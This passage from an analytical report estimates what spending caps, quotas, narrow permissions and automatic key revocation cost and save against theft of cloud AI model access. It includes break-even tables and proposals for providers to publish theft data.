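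Even a fast break-in can lead to a small bill. If the intruder had spent money throughout the 12.7 minutes, the cost would have been $25,400 at $2,000 a minute, or $635 at $50 a minute. A person can't stop a break-in that fast, but can still prevent nearly all of the loss if low quotas are in place.

New services need these limits from the start. Antipov reports that the median time before someone tried to exploit a new AI decoy fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026, and that the fastest attempt came after 87 seconds. A team that sets its cap a few hours after putting a model gateway online may be too late.

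### Can a faster response replace a ceiling?

Defenders can also use AI to respond faster. AWS's *Building AI defenses at scale* reports that an AI system cut the time its security engineers spend analysing logs from an average of six hours to seven minutes. The same reduction during a theft would cut losses during log analysis from $720,000 to $14,000 at $2,000 a minute, or from $18,000 to $350 at $50 a minute. AWS's figure covers its own specialists and log analysis in general, so a small company may gain much less. Even with faster analysis, someone still has to see the alert and have the authority to act on it.

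The bill can also be misleading after the response. One Gemini developer, cited by PPC Land, reported deleting every API key and then seeing charges grow by $200 in 20 minutes. The provider may have still been adding up earlier use, or another credential may have still been active. A responder who sees the total rising should check the request log before deciding which explanation is right.

The quickest response is to let a program disable the key as soon as an alert fires. This removes the hour a person takes to respond, but every false alarm then interrupts legitimate work. Suppose two false alarms a week each disable a key for half an hour. If a researcher's time costs $100 an hour, the research unit loses $50 each time, or $5,200 a year. The live product loses $260,000 a year if an hour's outage of the chatbot costs $5,000 in lost sales, refunds and customers who leave.

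The saving depends on how fast the thief runs up charges. At $50 a minute, ending the theft an hour sooner saves $3,000, so the interruptions would be justified only if the research unit had nearly two thefts a year. At $2,000 a minute with no cap, it saves $120,000, and one theft every 23 years would be enough. Low quotas limit the rate of spending, so a company that has them can leave most decisions to a person. For the live product, automatic shutdown makes sense only for signals that are almost never false, such as the use of a decoy credential.

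### What remains of the dispute about delay

The case for fixed ceilings is the strongest by this test, because a ceiling limits the loss even when every alert fails. It is weakest for services where the owner doesn't know q. For the Gemini models that Google serves from shared capacity, for example, the owner can't calculate the largest possible overrun, q × e, and can only set the cap low.

Narrow permissions reduce q and, unlike the other controls, can bring it to zero, though not for the chatbot's own key. The case for detection is strong where quotas keep the burn rate low or where a cap has to be high, as it does for the live product. It is also strong against intruders who stay for a long time. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* traced one such case, which lasted 16 days.

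Relying on alerts alone against a fast thief is much harder to justify. Muncaster reports that Google expects thieves to keep draining companies' quotas before anyone detects them.

People who hold the provider responsible can point out that customers can't control e, the enforcement delay. If a provider enforced the $5,000 cap in one minute instead of ten, the most a thief could take at $2,000 a minute would fall from $25,000 to $7,000. At $50 a minute, the maximum loss would fall by only $450. Faster enforcement would therefore most help customers with loose quotas, many of whom have probably never changed the defaults.

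### What the limits cost in a quiet year

The second question is whether this protection is worth its price. A company pays for strict limits every year, whether or not a thief turns up, and benefits only in a year with a theft. The break-even point is the yearly chance of theft at which the two sides match:

break-even chance = yearly cost of the limits ÷ loss prevented in one theft

For the research unit, assume that ten training runs a year have to wait for a larger quota or a new permission, and that one researcher loses a day's work, worth $800, each time. Once a year, legitimate spending reaches the cap and all ten researchers lose half a day. Someone spends four hours a month updating the rules, at $100 an hour. Refused requests cause two false alarms a week, and each takes 15 minutes to check.

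The chatbot seldom needs a new permission, and $50 a minute is far more than it uses, so neither control makes anyone wait. Its daily cap costs more because it can shut the chatbot down. We assume that a cap of $5,000 would do this for eight hours once a year, on an unusually busy day. A cap of $20,000 would do so once in 20 years.

| Yearly cost | Research unit | Live product, $5,000 cap | Live product, $20,000 cap |
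|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for quotas and permissions | $8,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Reaching the cap without a theft | $4,000 | $40,000 | $2,000 |
| Keeping the rules up to date | $4,800 | $4,800 | $4,800 |
| Checking false alarms | $2,600 | $2,600 | $2,600 |
| Total | $19,400 | $47,400 | $9,400 |

The eight-hour outage assumes that somebody lifts the cap or that it resets the next day. A monthly cap can be much worse if nobody lifts it, as Google Cloud's *Configure pay-as-you-go usage above quota* makes clear for Gemini Enterprise, one of Google's AI products for businesses. If the chatbot stayed down for the last 20 days of a month, the outage would cost $2.4 million, more than twice the $1 million theft. A sensible company would lift the cap sooner, but the example shows why somebody has to be on duty to lift a cap as well as to answer an alert.

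### Two break-even points

Suppose that, without limits, a thief would spend $2,000 a minute and the company would take 250 minutes to end the theft. That is slower than the weekday response but much faster than the weekend one. The theft would cost $500,000.

With the limits in place, a theft from the research unit costs at most $5,500, plus $4,000 of lost work when the cap takes effect. The limits therefore prevent a loss of $490,500:

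$19,400 ÷ $490,500 ≈ 4%, or one theft in 25 years.

If the live product has the $5,000 cap, the thief triggers an outage too. The loss is $5,500 of stolen use and $40,000 of downtime, so the limits prevent $454,500:

$47,400 ÷ $454,500 ≈ 10%, or one theft in ten years.

With the $20,000 cap, the alert ends the theft before the thief reaches the cap. The thief takes 250 × $50 = $12,500, and the chatbot keeps running:

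$9,400 ÷ $487,500 ≈ 2%, or one theft in about 50 years.

The size of the theft changes these results a great deal. The next table keeps the same 250 minutes but varies how fast an unlimited thief could spend:

| Loss without limits | Research unit | Live product, $5,000 cap | Live product, $20,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 48% | More than ten thefts a year | 25% |
| $500,000 | 4% | 10% | 2% |
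| $1 million | 2% | 5% | 1% |

The low cap on the live product is not worth its cost against a $50,000 theft, because it would prevent a loss of $4,500 per theft but cost $47,400 a year. A company mainly worried about an occasional cryptominer should not risk its service for that saving, but large thefts of model access can justify much more inconvenience.

The research unit and the live chatbot could lose the same amount to the same thief. Their break-even points differ because stopping researchers for half a day costs $4,000, while stopping the chatbot for eight hours costs $40,000. Either honest customers or a thief can reach the chatbot's cap, and the outage costs $40,000 each time.

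Unlike caps, narrow permissions barely disrupt the live product, because it calls the same model every day, but they slow researchers down whenever their work changes. The company should therefore set the strictest permissions on the live product and the strictest caps in the research unit.

### How far the assumptions matter

The research unit's result depends most on how long people wait. If each blocked run took five days of a researcher's time instead of one, the yearly cost would rise to $51,400 and the break-even chance to about 10%, the same as for the live product with a low cap. If researchers could usually switch to other work while they waited, the limits would cost much less than $19,400. A stopped training run is a smaller worry because, with two machines at $40 an hour each and a save every four hours, the unit would lose at most $320 of computing.

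If the provider forgave 80% of the charges from a $500,000 theft, the company would pay $100,000, and the research unit's break-even chance would rise to about 20%. The company would then have less reason to accept strict limits, although somebody would still bear the cost of the stolen computing. This supports the providers' argument that full refunds would make customers less careful.

The objection that strict limits cost too much is very weak for accounts that do neither research nor customer-facing AI work, almost regardless of the assumptions. Suppose that blocking all models and GPU machines in a payroll account costs $100 a year in upkeep. If the block would prevent a $500,000 theft, it pays for itself as long as the chance of that theft is at least one in 5,000 a year.

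The objection to strict limits is strongest for a busy service with a low cap, and supporters of detection are right to oppose such a cap. But they also have to count the cost of responding to alerts. If the live product has nobody on call and needs night cover at $60,000 a year, relying on alerts costs more than the low cap does. Supporters of ceilings can reasonably reply that a high cap and a quota well above normal use still protect a live service at little cost. Providers could reduce disruption by approving legitimate quota requests faster and by letting customers cap one key without stopping the others.

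### Figures that only providers have

The break-even points are useful only if the company can compare them with its real chance of theft. It can't work out that chance from the number of attacks, such as the 6.2 million attempts that AWS's AI decoys recorded in the third quarter of 2026, according to Antipov. Even a ninefold rise in attacks might increase losses only slightly if better defences stopped most of the extra attempts.

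Providers could publish the number of confirmed thefts each year per 100,000 accounts, broken down by the controls in place. For each group, they could give the median and largest losses, the time from the thief's first use to the alert, and the time from the alert to containment. They should report losses before and after refunds. These figures would show how often an alert arrives before spending reaches a cap, and whether companies with narrow permissions suffer fewer thefts or only smaller ones.

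Comparing companies that set caps with those that don't could still mislead, because companies that set caps are probably more careful in other ways. AWS could avoid this problem, because it has so far offered its spend limits to only some customers. It could choose the next customers at random, then compare losses among everyone who received the offer, whether or not they turned the limits on, with losses among those still waiting. The groups would need to be large. If the offer halved a yearly theft risk of one in 1,000, a group of 10,000 accounts would suffer about five thefts with the offer and ten without it, a difference that could easily be luck. With 200,000 accounts in each group, the numbers would be about 100 and 200, and the effect would be clear.

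Disruption from strict limits is easier to measure, and each company can do it alone. For three months, it can record every refused launch, how long the researcher waited and whether they had other work to do. It can compare past daily spending with several possible caps to see how often each would have stopped the service. It can also run an unannounced weekend drill and time how long someone takes to disable a test key.
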